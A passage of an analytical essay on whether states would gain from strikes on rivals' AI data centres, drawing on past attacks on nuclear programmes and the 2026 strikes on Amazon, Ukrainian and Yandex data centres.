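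Suppose B has a modest conventional army, and a strike carries a one-in-ten chance of retaliation that would inflict a loss of 3 on A. The expected loss is 0.3, and the strike is worthwhile. If B has nuclear weapons and a nuclear war would inflict a loss of 100 on A, even a one-in-a-hundred chance of war brings an expected loss of 1, and the strike is not worthwhile. The strike would have to gain a much longer delay, or delay a capability much more worth delaying, to justify that risk. As in the calculation for a full war, A's leaders can leave out the chance that B is about to attack them.

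Each term on the left is easy to overestimate. A target may survive, or may turn out to be less important than it looked. The delay can even be negative if the attack makes the rival work harder. The value of a year depends on what the rival would have done with the capability, which has to be forecast. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let its owner disarm or safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power. If that is right, a year without a Chinese or American AGI is worth less to the other side than people who expect a decisive advantage think. A government may also gain very little from a two-year delay if it only waits for the same problem to return.

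### What strikes on nuclear programmes have bought

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best available record of preventive denial. The figures for delay in the table below are mostly guesses.

| Attack | Aim | Delay | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, June 1981 (Israel) | Stop Iraq from making plutonium for bombs | Disputed; by 1991 Iraq was close to a bomb by another route | No immediate military reply |
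| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, September 2007 (Israel) | Stop a reactor before it began operating | No known reconstruction | None |
| Stuxnet, Iran, around 2009–10 (widely attributed to the United States and Israel) | Slow uranium enrichment at Natanz | Estimates run from very little to about two years | No open reply; later cyberattacks on American banks |
| Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 (Israel and the United States) | Destroy enrichment plants and related sites | Early official estimates ran from months to two years | Missiles fired at Israel and at an American base; inspectors shut out |
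| Iran, from February 2026 (United States and Israel) | Several, including nuclear denial and a change of government | Slowed but not stopped, as of August 2026 | A long war and disruption of Gulf shipping |

#### Osirak

Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. An Iranian air raid the previous September had done little damage. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs". According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not strike back. Libya hoped to retaliate by bombing Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was much interested in helping. Iraq later fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf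 War, but they missed.

The expected harm to Israel from retaliation had been small. How long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is much harder to judge. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. In a 2010 passage quoted in the New Statesman, Braut-Hegghammer dated the start of this well-funded programme to September 1981, three months after the raid. Braut-Hegghammer explained in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraqi scientists had wanted Osirak mainly for know-how that would help them if Iraq later acquired a reactor better suited to making plutonium. By 1991 Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

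Soon after the bombing, American officials thought that it had set Iraq back temporarily, by limiting its access to material and technical help, but might have heightened its interest in nuclear weapons. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes their State Department intelligence assessment of 17 August 1981. Dan Reiter estimated that Iraq's nuclear programme then grew from 400 scientists and 400 million dollars to 7,000 scientists and 10 billion dollars, figures that RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) reproduces.

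These figures measure effort, which is a poor guide to progress. Braut-Hegghammer also found that the new programme was grossly inefficient and that the attack had forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq spent about 25 times as much money and still had no bomb after ten years. A defender of the raid can reasonably count those ten years as a success, because Begin had feared several bombs much sooner. A critic can answer that Iraq had no organised weapons programme to delay at the time. Both arguments depend on what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Iraq's terrible war with Iran might have persuaded him to build a bomb anyway.

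It is easier to show that the raid on Osirak left outsiders knowing less about Iraq's nuclear programme. Saddam let international inspectors confirm the reactor's destruction while his scientists worked elsewhere. This secrecy made the American strikes of 1991 less likely to succeed. Bombers missed some nuclear sites because, as Fuhrmann notes, Washington did not know they existed or where they were.

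#### Al-Kibar

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 looks more successful. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help, and it had not begun operating. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the Air Force could have destroyed the target easily, but he refused because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback". The reaction to Israel's strike was milder than he had feared. Few governments complained, and Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

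Braut-Hegghammer suggests why Iraq and Syria might have responded so differently. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find another supplier. One that is close to making its own nuclear fuel has more to build on and may become more determined. If it has already mastered the whole process, its engineers can replace what they lost, and an attack may speed up its pursuit of a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer therefore warned in 2011 that bombing Iran could have the opposite of the intended effect. The hypothesis rests on very few cases, however, and Syria's civil war, which began in 2011, would have made rebuilding difficult anyway.

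#### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. Journalists and former officials have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted making it. The worm spread through Windows computers until it reached the industrial controllers that ran centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. A centrifuge separates the lighter, more useful kind of uranium by spinning gas at very high speed. Stuxnet changed the speed enough to damage the machines while showing the operators recordings of normal readings, so for some time they blamed bad parts or their own mistakes.

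The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm had broken about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. American officials told reporters that the whole sabotage campaign had set Iran back a year and a half to two years. Outside analysts were more doubtful, because Iran replaced the broken machines within months and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising through 2010.

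Iran never openly retaliated for Stuxnet. American officials blamed Iran for attacks that disrupted the websites of American banks from late 2011, but nobody can say how much of that was revenge and how much was a response to sanctions. The worm killed no one, and Iranian leaders could play down the damage, which made it easier for them to let it pass than if they had been bombed. Its effect on Iran's nuclear program was probably small, and once security firms had published its code, Iran knew what to look for.

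#### Iran from June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day air campaign against Iran, and on 22 June the United States joined by attacking the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israeli officials called the campaign preemptive, although it was aimed at a weapon that Iran did not yet have. Israel also attacked missile launchers, air defences and commanders, partly to weaken Iran's retaliation. So a denial campaign can also try to disarm the victim, at least when the victim's weapons are conventional and the attacker can survive retaliation with those that remain. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, some at an American base in Qatar, before both sides accepted a ceasefire.

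The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well. In an early assessment that leaked within days, American military intelligence estimated the delay at a few months. In July 2025 the Pentagon estimated it at one to two years.

Michael Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, had argued that Iran would probably rebuild after a strike, perhaps in small hidden sites or deep underground, and that its enemies might need to attack again in the following months and years. The attackers began a second war on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first had ended. The opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American government gave several reasons for the attacks, from countering an imminent Iranian threat to preventing a nuclear weapon.

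*Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) reports that by August, officials and experts believed the conflict might have slowed Iran's nuclear programme but had not stopped it. The main reason was that a stockpile of enriched uranium had apparently survived. In February, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran was storing about 970 pounds (440 kilograms) of uranium enriched to 60 per cent near Isfahan. After a few weeks of further processing, that would be enough for nine or ten bombs, though building working weapons would take longer. Most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade is done by the time it reaches 60 per cent, so Iran would need only a small number of centrifuges to finish. The attackers had destroyed the large machinery but left its small, portable product, and anyone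 who bombs chips in the hope of destroying an AI model faces the same problem.

Nobody outside Iran can now check how much delay the attacks caused. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites since June 2025, according to a 19 November report, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is particularly worried about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, and inspectors have never seen it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. In June 2026, Western officials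 judged that the risk of a secret Iranian effort to build a bomb was higher than before the first attacks, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*.

Those officials were assessing Iran's equipment and also its intentions, which are hard to read. Iran had no known bomb in late November 2026, 17 months after the first strikes, so the more hopeful estimates of the delay have not been proved wrong. But a war has been going on for most of that time, and it may have done more than the June 2025 damage to keep Iranian engineers from working.

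The harm from Iran's retaliation has been much clearer. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that after six months of the second war, Iran was still disrupting the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes, and that the fighting was draining American military stocks and political support. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American intelligence analysts expected the strikes to leave Tehran's negotiating position unchanged. By September they thought Tehran better understood its own military strengths and the limits of American pressure, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026).

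Not all of this should be attributed to preventive denial. A government that has lost its leader and is fighting for survival has far more reason to retaliate than one that has lost a factory, and Iran's retaliation to the smaller campaign in June 2025 was much more limited. But that campaign did not achieve enough to satisfy the governments that launched it, and within a year they were fighting the larger one. An estimate of a strike's downsides should include the chance that the attacker will feel it has to strike again.

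### When governments attack, and when they hold back

In *Attacking the Atom*, the American political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011) looked for patterns across 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombers missed or planners did not know where the important sites were. In November 1943, for instance, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and set production back by a few months.

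Strikes worked best when the attacker moved long before the threat was imminent. This fits the logic of denial, because an early programme often depends on one building and one foreign supplier, as Iraq's and Syria's did. A government that waits until its rival is close to success has better evidence of what the rival is doing but fewer ways to stop it. However, early strikes are also the ones other states are most likely to condemn, which is a problem for a government that wants legal or diplomatic cover.

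Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined why governments attack other states' nuclear facilities. They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state had attacked such facilities or seriously considered it. Attackers' decisions depended on how threatening they found the other state's programme, and the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter them. In the version published in a journal (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), an attack, or serious thought of one, was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict or if the target was highly autocratic. The estimate for past conflict was nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team obtained the same figure in 2020 using the data and code that Fuhrmann and Kreps had made available.

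The study's finding that retaliation does not deter attackers comes from attacks on states without nuclear weapons, whose retaliation was mostly bearable. It is weak evidence of how governments behave when retaliation could destroy their cities. Even when the target had no nuclear weapons, some individual decisions suggest that fear of the consequences can deter an attack. Fuhrmann reports that the United States refrained from bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because of the military consequences. Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, among other things. A statistical study can miss such effects if the governments that feel most threatened by a programme also face the worst retaliation.

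In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps also argued that an attack on Iran was less likely than newspapers suggested and would probably not work well. Only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities had taken place since 1941, both by Israel against states it had fought in several wars, and Israel and Iran had no such history. Iran's facilities were scattered, some might be secret, and its engineers could rebuild without much foreign help. The prediction that an attack would not work well has held up well. Israel did not attack until June 2025, 13 years later, and by then the two countries had exchanged missile and air strikes twice, in April and October 2024. The attack therefore followed the kind of violent conflict that Fuhrmann and Kreps had found to make strikes more likely.

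The United States and China are an uncertain case by the study's measure. Their armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, China is autocratic, and many American officials regard Chinese AI as a serious threat. But China has a kind of retaliatory force that no state in the study had.

### China in 1964 and 1969

In the early 1960s President Kennedy worried that a nuclear-armed China would behave recklessly, and American officials considered attacking its nuclear plants. Their options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs and, according to Fuhrmann, using tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 the American envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action and got no encouragement.

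The idea failed nearly every term of the test. A State Department study in the spring of 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political cost or military risk, which implies that each year of delay was worth little. Success was also doubtful. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the one it tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plutonium reactor might have caused very little delay. In September, President Johnson and his advisers had decided to let China test its bomb rather than attack without provocation.

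An attack on China would have been a clear example of a preventive denial strike. China had no nuclear weapons, so nobody in these discussions had to plan for Chinese nuclear retaliation. China could have fought in Asia with its enormous army, or perhaps asked the Soviet Union for help, though relations between the two were already poor.

Five years later, the Soviet Union considered attacking some of the same sites. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Soviet forces destroyed China's nuclear installations. China had fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967. By 1969 it had a few nuclear weapons that bombers or medium-range missiles could carry to Soviet territory.

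Bombing the plants would still have been an act of denial, because they made material for future bombs. But an attack on the plants alone would have left China able to retaliate with its existing weapons. To prevent that, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy the weapons too, making the operation a preventive disarming strike against a still-small arsenal. If China had, hypothetically, 40 deliverable weapons and the Soviet Union destroyed 95 per cent of them, two would be left, and either might destroy a Soviet city. An American attack on the same plants in 1964 could have gone badly wrong without exposing any American city to a Chinese bomb.

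Because Chinese leaders now had a retaliatory force to lose, they took precautions against a Soviet attack in October 1969. A Soviet delegation was due in Beijing for border talks, and they feared that its arrival would be cover for a surprise attack. Most of them left the capital, and the armed forces went on alert. The Soviet Union did not attack, and historians still disagree about how seriously its leaders had considered it. Fuhrmann treats the episode as evidence against the theorist Kenneth Waltz, who thought preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states hard to imagine. Soviet officials could evidently imagine one, but to strike China's factories they now needed to know where its missiles and bombers were.

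## Whether destroying AI compute would remove the means to retaliate

A strike on AI data centres would leave the victim able to retaliate if its weapons work without those sites, as a Soviet attack on China's nuclear plants would have in 1969. Some weapons need AI compute more than others, but they need it mostly to run existing models, which takes far less hardware than training new ones.

### Training new models and running old ones

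Suppose, with invented numbers, that State B has 20 data centres and that its armed forces need 2 per cent of the chips to run all their AI models. State A destroys the three largest sites, which hold 70 per cent of the chips. B has to stop training its next model, but the remaining 30 per cent is still 15 times what the armed forces need. They have enough as long as the share of chips that survives is at least the share they need. A would therefore have to destroy more than 98 per cent of the chips to leave them short, but far fewer if it only wanted to delay the next model.

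Besides chips, a surviving site needs a copy of the model's weights, recent data and a working link to the people who use it. Armed forces usually allow secret data only at approved sites. If B has approved just two and A hits both, the models that handle secret data stop, however many commercial sites survive. B's engineers could move the work elsewhere, but that might take days or weeks, which is a long time in a war. A planner judging whether a strike would weaken B's ability to retaliate should therefore count the sites that are ready to take over military work, rather than B's total stock of chips.

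The table below gives rough answers for each kind of retaliation. They are judgements based on how the weapons work and on earlier wars, because no state has yet had to retaliate after losing its largest training sites.

| Means of reply | If B loses its large training sites | If B also loses most of its capacity to run models |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | No effect for years | Little effect, unless warning or command depends on a model |
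| Conventional missiles | No immediate effect | Slower to find moving targets, starting at once |
| Cyber operations | Existing tools still work, but go stale over months | Fewer operations at the same time, starting at once |
| Sabotage | No effect | Very little effect |
| Military systems that run AI models | Existing models keep working | They stop at once, unless another site or a manual procedure takes over |

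### What each kind of reply needs

#### Nuclear forces

The United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles in submarines and silos by the 1960s, decades before anyone trained a large AI model. States with little AI can deter much stronger rivals. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is minuscule next to South Korea's or America's but whose nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Russia could also retaliate despite lagging in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russian AI is as much as three to five years behind that of the United States and China.

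Fearon asked whether a rival with AGI could disarm a nuclear state. This is a harder test than losing a training site, because the attacker targets the weapons and command systems themselves. Even then, he expected the defender to have many countermeasures. It could isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and sender and receiver could use printed tables of random codes. In an emergency, crews could load a missile's targets from an isolated computer and launch it without further contact, though Fearon considered this dangerous. None of these measures needs a large data centre. Fearon also thought a cyberattack would disable command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

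Weapons laboratories use supercomputers to check that ageing warheads will still work. If a strike destroyed those machines, engineers might slowly lose confidence in the arsenal, but the warheads would work as well immediately after the strike as before it. The strike could do more to impair retaliation if a government relied on an AI model to screen its radar data or pass on its launch orders. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not rule out AI in the warning systems that inform the decision, and outsiders know little about how far either country has gone in using it there.

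#### Conventional missiles

Missiles carry their own guidance computers, and crews can store the coordinates of air bases, ports and power stations long before a war because these targets don't move. AI is more useful against ships and mobile launchers, which forces have to find again every few hours. Several news organisations reported that American forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). If they suddenly lost it, they would probably strike more slowly and miss some targets, though they bombed Iraq for weeks in 1991 without any such model.

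Iran is better evidence that a state can retaliate without much AI. It had no AI industry on the scale of America's or China's when it fired missiles at Israel and disrupted Gulf shipping.

#### Cyber operations and sabotage

Hackers benefit from AI more directly, because a model can search software for flaws and write the code to exploit them. A state that lost its training sites would still have its finished models, its list of known flaws and whatever access its hackers had already gained to the enemy's networks. It could use these to retaliate in the first days of a war. They would lose value as defenders repaired their software, so without the ability to train new models, the state would gradually fall behind.

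If the attacker also destroyed most of the chips that run AI models, the attacked state's hackers could not work on as many targets at once. They could still do harm with older methods, as the makers of Stuxnet did before today's models existed. It is hard to say how much more damage a state could do with AI, because governments hide their best tools.

Sabotage depends on people, explosives and hiding places. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. He also suggests that a nuclear state facing a nearly perfect missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country. Either kind of operation takes months to prepare, but a government that has already hidden its drones or bombs needs very little computing to use them.

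#### Military systems that run AI models

If these systems run at only one site, destroying it stops them at once. Kahn notes that some of the Pentagon's command networks use the same commercial cloud infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. The Pentagon splits a $9 billion cloud programme among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Having four suppliers gives the Pentagon many possible fallback sites, but software written for Amazon's machines may need weeks of work before it can run on Google's.

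Amazon's design illustrates what a fallback can withstand. Kelvin Chan explains in *Iran's revenge* (2026) that the company groups its data centres into 39 regions, each divided into at least three separate zones. If one building fails, others in the same zone usually take over without customers noticing. Zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of one another, which keeps delays short. That distance is sensible for surviving a fire or flood, but an enemy with enough drones can attack several zones and strike again the next month.

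### When fear gives no reason to strike

In the earlier model of reciprocal fear, striking is better for A than waiting if A believes the chance that B will attack is above a / (a + b − c), where A loses a if only A strikes, b if only B does, and c if both do. If A strikes a training site instead of missile silos, B can still attack at full strength, so c equals b. The threshold becomes a / a, which is 1 for any positive a. Even if A's leaders were certain that B was about to attack, bombing the training site would not reduce their losses.

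A might even lose more by striking, because it cannot use the same missile on both a data centre and a launcher. c could therefore be higher than b, which would put the threshold above 1, where no probability of attack could reach it.

In practice, the strike might slightly reduce the damage to A. Suppose that B's attack would do 100 units of damage to A, 5 of them through cyberattacks, and that B's hackers would do half as much damage without AI. If A destroys 80 per cent of B's chips, and the hackers' use of AI falls by the same proportion, the damage falls by 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 units. So b is 100 and c is 98. If B would answer an unprovoked strike with nearly everything it has, a might be 90, and the threshold is 90 / 92, or about 0.98.

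The threshold is less reassuring if A's leaders expect B to respond only mildly to the loss of a data centre. With a at 10, it falls to 10 / 12, or about 0.83. A small military benefit can therefore matter if A expects little retaliation. But even if A were sure of being attacked, striking the data centre would only cut its losses from 100 to 98, and A could probably reduce them more by aiming at B's launchers. B would also probably move chips from training to its hackers, which would leave almost no reduction in A's losses.

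#### What would change the answer

The calculation would change greatly if B's retaliatory force depended on a few sites and had no backup. Suppose B plans to answer an attack with 5,000 long-range drones, and one data centre combines satellite and radar data to find their targets. Without the centre, most of the drones would have no targets. If striking it cuts A's loss in a war from 100 to 30, and B's reply to an unprovoked strike would also cost A 30, the threshold is 30 / (30 + 70) = 0.3, lower than the 0.4 in the earlier example of vulnerable missiles. The data centre would be part of B's command systems, so an attack on it would be a disarming first strike.

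B could avoid this danger at fairly little expense by keeping copies of the software at distant sites, putting a smaller model on each drone, or storing a list of fixed targets for use when the link fails. If B also had nuclear submarines that didn't depend on the data centre, A would still face their warheads after disabling the drones.

Governments might come to depend on a few sites without deciding to. If a model does a job well for several years, the officers who used to do it by hand retire, and nobody practises the old procedure. An enemy would find it hard to tell whether this had happened. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, noted in Egypt Independent that data centres aren't labelled as holding military data, and that one building can hold both military and commercial work. A's planners might therefore overestimate B's dependence and bomb a data centre, believing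 this would disarm B.

A large bombing campaign against B's data centres could also partly disarm it. To reach sites deep inland, A might first have to destroy radars and air defences, some of which might protect B's missile bases or warn it of a nuclear attack. Losing those radars and air defences, rather than the chips, would then weaken B's ability to retaliate.

### The attacks on data centres in 2026

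Armed forces attacked data centres in two wars in 2026. None of these attacks was a first strike, because both wars had already begun, but they show how much a government can still do after losing data centres. They also had purposes other than disarming or denial. An attack may be coercive, meaning that the attacker does some harm and threatens more unless the victim changes its behaviour. It may also be ordinary attrition, which wears down the enemy's economy and forces.

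#### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began their second campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain. According to a company statement quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places the water used to put out fires did further damage. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Chan described the disruption as localised and limited, unlike the worldwide outages that faulty Amazon software had caused.

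In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Markovic reports that most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them. Amazon's redundancy had protected against the loss of a building but could not protect against damage to several zones.

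Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran hit the Bahrain site in March to identify the part such centres played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn notes that American forces ran some of their work on Amazon's cloud, including Claude for certain intelligence tasks, though it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted it. Iran attacked in Bahrain again on 21 July. NDTV quoted the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, calling the target an "intelligence data centre" that played a major role in supplying the American army with information.

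If that was the real aim, the attacks were partly disarming, since intelligence and communications help a state strike back. Other Iranian statements were plainly coercive threats, which are useful to Iran only if it leaves some targets intact. The Guards had warned they would target American technology companies if assassinations continued, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. They also published a list of 29 technology sites in the region they planned to attack, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In October, Iran's security chief threatened data centres and undersea cables if the fighting resumed.

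The attacks also fit Iran's wider effort to make the war expensive for the Gulf states, whose refineries and oil exports it had been hitting too. There is less evidence that the attacks were preventive. Iran did threaten Stargate UAE, an enormous AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi, and the Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that the project is now under review. Iran may therefore have delayed some future AI compute, but neither Fars nor the Guards gave that as the reason for hitting Amazon.

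The United States could still retaliate. It kept bombing Iran and, according to Egypt Independent, attacked an Iranian data centre in response. The same article reports that the two sides had hit at least five data centres between them by early August.

#### Ukrainian data centres

Russia had bombed Ukraine's power stations and railways for years before it turned to data centres in September 2026. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* reports that it hit several in Kyiv between 23 and 25 September. On the first day, about 100,000 households had internet problems. The next night, an attack destroyed a data centre used by the hosting company MiroHost.

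Backups limited the losses at two other companies. Datagroup's data centre was damaged on 25 September, but its services continued from other sites. A strike at about the same time shut down Cosmonova's data centre and took several television channels off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Cosmonova had kept copies of its customers' data elsewhere, so the shutdown interrupted its services but it lost no records.

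Russia's defence ministry said that the centres processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. A further statement, reported in Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026), named the companies Omega Telecom and Kyivstar and claimed that the strikes had cut off internet services used by soldiers. If these claims are true, the strikes were an attempt to partly disarm Ukraine by damaging its command systems. The head of a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity replied that the authorities had seen no damage to military communications. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought that Russia was mainly trying to weaken Ukraine's economy because Russian ground offensives had failed that year.

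Ukraine has good reason to deny any damage to its army's communications, so the official's statement is weak evidence by itself. But on 8 October, two weeks after the attacks on Kyiv, Ukrainian drones reached a data centre southeast of Moscow. The Russian strikes had not stopped Ukraine from planning and carrying out a long-range attack, whatever they had done to its networks.

#### Yandex

That data centre, in Sasovo, belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine as well as taxi, cloud and AI services. Ukraine hit a second Yandex site in the Kaluga region on 9 October and a third in Vladimir on 11 October, according to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely, and the Kaluga site lost part of its equipment. People in dozens of Russian cities, and in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia,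 could not order taxis or use banking services.

President Volodymyr Zelensky presented the first strike as retaliation. After mentioning Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres, he told reporters, "We hit back" (Meduza, *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’*, 2026). By then Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places the strikes within a Ukrainian campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on. The retaliation may have been coercive, if Kyiv hoped that Moscow would stop hitting its data centres. It was also attrition, and Ukraine soon widened it with further strikes on a data centre belonging to Sber, a large bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte (Euronews, *Ukraine hits Russian data centres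 in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*, 2026).

It was also reasonable to suspect a preventive purpose, because Yandex trains language models. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set Russian AI back because Yandex's three supercomputers used Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia would find hard to replace. But on 26 October Yandex announced that all three machines had survived and that it was moving them to new sites. The company said they would continue to train language models, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that they were not yet back online at the time. Yandex has an obvious interest in reassuring its customers, but if its account is right, Ukraine shut two large data centres and disabled part of a third without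 destroying the chips that mattered most for training.

Ordinary customers suffered more lasting harm. Yandex restored 97.16 per cent of the customer data in its cloud service but could not recover the rest, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had kept no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that by 2 December the company had restored access to 99.99 per cent of files in its separate storage service, Yandex Disk. Repairing the buildings was expected to take much longer, and RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* put the time at months.

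Russia's armed forces kept attacking throughout the Yandex strikes. On 10 October, between the second and third strikes, Russian bombs killed 20 people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, according to ABC News. That attack may have had nothing to do with Yandex, but it is evidence that Russia could still carry out bombings during the outages in its taxi apps. There is no sign that the outages affected Russia's nuclear forces.

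### How far a strike between nuclear powers would differ

In both wars, the side that lost data centres kept fighting, which supports setting b equal to c for a strike on commercial compute. This is a weak test, however, because the Ukrainian sites mostly carried internet traffic and hosted websites, and Yandex's data centre at Sasovo provided consumer services alongside AI training. If a future Chinese or American army ran much of its targeting from a few AI data centres, losing them might be far more serious than losing Sasovo was for Russia.

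The attacks are weaker evidence about whether a nuclear power would choose to retaliate. Iran hit an American company's property in other countries, so only Ukraine bombed data centres on a nuclear power's own territory. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But by the time of the Sasovo raid, the two countries had been at war for more than four and a half years, and Ukrainian drones had been hitting many other kinds of targets inside Russia for much of that time. An American attack on data centres in China would start a war between two countries at peace, and Chinese leaders would have to judge what further attacks to expect.

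The targets also mattered less to their owners than a leading AI project would. Russia was years behind in AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations expected Ukraine's strikes to have minimal effect on the global race. Chinese leaders who believed that an attack had destroyed their best chance of matching the United States might take far greater risks to retaliate.

A few drones were enough to shut down a Yandex site, but an attempt to stop a major Chinese project would probably involve many sites and a much larger force. Chinese radar operators would see missiles or bombers heading inland before they could be sure of the targets. Even if American planners had aimed every missile at a data centre, Chinese commanders might have only minutes to decide whether some were headed for their silos.

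## How much delay a strike on AI compute could buy

An attacker that accepted those dangers would be hoping to gain time. How much it gained would depend on what the strike destroyed and how quickly its rival could replace it. Yandex says Ukraine's attacks did not damage its supercomputers. But suppose State A burns the chips along with the building.

### What a strike destroys and what it leaves

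The table lists what State B would lose and keep after a successful strike on its largest training site. The replacement times assume ordinary peacetime orders and no second attack.

| What B had | After the strike | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the site | Lost | Months, or longer under export controls |
| Buildings and cooling plant | Lost | Roughly 4 to 15 months |
| Large transformers | Lost if A hits the substation | Often two years or more |
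| Unfinished training run | Mostly safe, if engineers saved the weights elsewhere | Resumes once B finds enough chips |
| Finished models, code and training methods | Safe in copies | None |
| Researchers and engineers | Mostly safe | None |
| Other data centres | Still working | None |
| Chip factories and suppliers | Still working | None, unless A attacks them too |

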